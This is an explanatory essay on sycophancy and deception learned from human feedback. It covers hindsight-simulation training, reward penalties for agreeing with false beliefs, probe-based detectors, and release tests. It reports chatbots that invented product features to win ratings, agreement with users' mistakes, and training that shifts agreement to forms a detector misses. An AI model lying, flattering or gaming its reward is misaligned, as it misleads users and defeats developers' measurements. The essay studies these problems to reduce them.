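People can't check some advice until they have acted on it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect feedback after showing the rater a simulated outcome.

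Their main test involves a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three models or none. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features, so the customer has to ask about them. Once the customer has decided, a language model simulates the customer finding out whether the television has the feature. The rater then compares this shop's service with another shop's. During training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, the rater and the simulator.

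Feedback given straight after the conversation rewards anything that makes the customer expect a good purchase, including a lie. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought and what the product can really do, so a lie that leads to a bad purchase is no longer rewarded.

Liang and colleagues measured how well customers did with a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 chatbot learned to invent product features, and average utility ended at −0.71. With hindsight feedback, average utility was 0.18, and it was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes.

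Two hundred people each went through one shopping scenario with one of two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. They rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
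| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In this study, unlike the earlier studies of advice and thumbs ratings, each person rated the same conversation before and after learning its consequences. Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with utility.

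Shopping is an unusually easy case for this method. The researchers told participants what they needed, nobody spent any money, and a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. To use it for the tenant's question, a developer would have to simulate how her landlord would react to a letter, and perhaps how a court would rule months later.

Ratings given in hindsight can also miss what a chatbot left out. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models definitely had them, at \$770 and \$950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the \$950 one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option. Showing the rater the details of every product would have exposed the omission. Liang and colleagues tested this in simulation, but people rarely get that much information about the options they didn't choose.

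The simulator's mistakes are another possible weakness. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because the simulator can work without seeing the conversation. Hiding the conversation stops the chatbot's wording from influencing the simulator, but training can still favour recommendations whose outcomes the simulator consistently overrates, which is the usual problem of over-optimisation.

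### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

If a developer can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, g(y)$$

and the penalty for a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

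$m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$. The penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which exactly cancels any increase. If training alone would reduce agreement, $\lambda$ is zero.

In the star example, a penalty of 0.2 stars keeps agreement at 20% at any $\beta$. When scores vary, the penalty needed depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier case, corrections all earn 4.2 stars, while 5% of agreeing answers earn 5 and the rest earn 3.95. Stopping agreement from growing then requires no penalty at $\beta = 2$, 0.22 stars at $\beta = 5$ and 0.60 stars at $\beta = 15$.

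Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works, measured by KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy. The divergence has two parts. One depends on the overall share of agreeing answers, and the other on the relative probabilities of answers within each group. Changing those relative probabilities would add to the divergence without reducing agreement, so the best policy preserves them and only lowers the share of agreeing answers to its starting level. Training can therefore still favour good corrections over poor ones.

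A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement at its starting level. The average can stay the same even if agreement rises on some prompts and falls on others. Suppose agreeing answers have an advantage of 0.4 stars on half the prompts and none on the rest, and the chatbot starts by agreeing 20% of the time on both halves. At $\beta = 15$, a single penalty of about 0.34 keeps the average at 20%, but the chatbot agrees with 40% of mistakes in the first half and almost none in the second.

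Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their formula in training. The best evidence for this kind of penalty comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman used about 400 examples to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, to recognise sycophantic answers. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

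To test this, they asked a chatbot to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They measured how often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem, and subtracted how often they did when the user disliked it. They then applied best-of-N with up to 32 draws, using UltraRM, a public reward model. Drawing more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic with the original reward and less sycophantic with the corrected one. The experiment doesn't show whether the comments became worse in other ways, or whether the penalty would still work under reinforcement learning, which can move a chatbot much further from its starting point than 32 draws can.

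Another reward model, Starling, didn't need the correction. More draws reduced sycophancy even with its original reward, though the penalty reduced it faster. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling may have avoided human bias because it was trained only on AI-generated preferences, or that it may have been too small to learn to reward sycophancy. They somewhat doubt the first explanation because the model that generated those preferences was itself sycophantic.

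### When the detector misses something

The penalty requires a way to detect agreement, such as a probe or another language model. Suppose the detector in the star example misses one agreeing answer in twenty, perhaps because the agreement is only implied. The penalty doesn't apply to these missed answers, so training at $\beta = 15$ makes them far more common.

| Penalty | Answers that really agree | Answers that the detector flags |
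|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 19% |
| 0.2 stars | 33% | 16% |
| 1 star | 20% | almost none |

With the smaller penalty, the developer sees agreement fall while it is actually rising. With the larger one, the problem seems solved, but the chatbot has only switched from open agreement to agreement the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk, since people often imply their beliefs and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Developers could look for this hidden agreement with a second detector not used in training, or by having people read a sample of answers.

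A detector can also penalise agreement with users who are right. Papadatos and Freedman found that the probe treated all agreement as sycophantic when they trained it only on questions of opinion. They added film reviews that the user sometimes judged correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. Shapira and colleagues' formula avoids this by applying the penalty only when the user's belief is false, but the developer must then know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for quiz questions but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

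OpenAI has trained deployed models in a similar way. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-5, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. A lower sycophancy score after such training is encouraging, but a test with a different scoring method would be more convincing.

### Optimising less, or for other things too

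Stopping training early, or staying closer to the starting policy, works best against noise and only slows the growth of a bias. In the star example, the average rating that users would endorse is highest before training begins, so there is no good moment to stop. Similarly, utility declined steadily under immediate feedback in Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation.

Staying close to the starting policy also helps only if that policy is reasonably honest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The table gives the average sycophancy scores of the three models.

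| Test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or failing to challenge someone who wants advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If that is typical, a penalty that only prevents an increase will leave most of the sycophancy in place. Developers would then also need to improve the example answers they use for fine-tuning.

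This doesn't show that ratings from users are harmless, because none of these open models learned from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and AI models rather than people generated much of their preference data. Developers still have a strong reason to examine earlier stages, because they can't tell which stage caused the problem if they test only the final model.

Another option is to combine ratings with rewards that don't depend on what people like. OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its written principles alongside whether users like the answers. These other rewards can counteract rater bias if they carry enough weight and differ from the ratings where the raters are biased. The failed GPT-4o update suggests that changing the mix of rewards can easily undo this correction.

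Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Two of Yang and colleagues' models had a final stage of training with automatically checkable rewards. Their sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons, mostly by a few points or less. The largest rise was for OLMo 3, which agreed with the user's opinion 82% of the time before this stage and 94% afterwards. A likely reason is that maths problems seldom include a user's mistaken opinion, so a chatbot can earn the reward without learning to disagree. The developer would have to include problems in which the user suggests a wrong answer to teach it that.

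The effect of written principles depends on their wording. In the experiment with AI-written marking instructions in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the instructions for "supportiveness" marked down answers that challenged the user's position. The model trained with them agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than the one trained with instructions that favoured the opposite. Instructions that favoured the opposite of such values lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement below the rate with a neutral judge in 19 of 20 cases, but only by about one point on average. A developer who wants a supportive chatbot would do better to state that support includes correcting mistakes.

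### Tests and vetoes before release

A release test can reveal a bias that the ratings and the reward share, though it doesn't improve either. The tests and vetoes OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update serve this purpose, and the vetoes are meant to apply even when A/B tests look good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback.

Whether a model seems to have become less sycophantic can depend on the test, so a company could choose which result to report. Yang and colleagues' smallest model, SmolLM3, gave up correct answers in 53% of cases after fine-tuning and 43% in its final version, but it shared the user's opinion 92% of the time at both stages.

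A test that counts every agreement as a failure would reward a chatbot that disagrees with everything. *From Preference Data to Personalization* avoids this by labelling each claim in advance, so that agreeing with a valid one doesn't count against the model. Its automatic grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it, so a test with only polite, open-minded users would miss much of the problem.

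The same experiments suggest that a developer could reduce inappropriate agreement without retraining by leaving out the user's profile when a question calls for a factual correction, though the answers would be less personal. The 7-point increase from adding the profile, described earlier, shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated technical conversation came between the profile and the question. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

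No fixed set of tests will catch everything, as the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed. Expert testers can notice things that nobody thought to measure, but they can also miss the main problem. Before the GPT-4o update launched, OpenAI's testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, which they didn't explicitly report. A veto would have helped only if the company had been willing to delay a popular update because of a vague sense that something was off.

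OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new, more specific sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance, that accompanied an update in October 2025. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reports that answers falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common. The tests cover some of the conversations in which uncritical support can do the most harm, but they don't measure sycophancy in general.

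### Recent results and the cost in approval

The clearest recent improvement in a deployed model came from new training data rather than a new way of using ratings. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic reports that it added training data on relationship advice for Claude Opus 4.7. The sycophancy rate for such advice was half that of the previous version, Opus 4.6, and the model also improved on other subjects. According to Papadatos and Freedman, an earlier attempt by other researchers, which fine-tuned on artificial examples about language-processing research, reduced sycophancy on that subject by 20% but didn't help with politics or philosophy.

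Anthropic's result compares two versions of a model, which may differ in other ways, and relies on an automatic classifier. The classifier checks, for example, whether Claude pushes back and gives praise in proportion to merit, according to the company's description quoted in Willison (2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It is also especially hard to say what the right answer would have been on those two subjects.

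A halved sycophancy rate doesn't show whether users liked the model less, and experiments that measured approval found very different effects. In Naveed and Fain's study, telling a chatbot to put accuracy first lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. In Liang and colleagues' study, training with hindsight lowered the immediate rating by only 0.05 points, well within chance. The first chatbot discussed people's political opinions, while the second told them which television to buy. Most shoppers aren't attached to a wrong belief about a television, so honesty barely affected the chatbot's immediate rating. Once they knew how their purchase had turned out, they rated the honest chatbot a full point higher.
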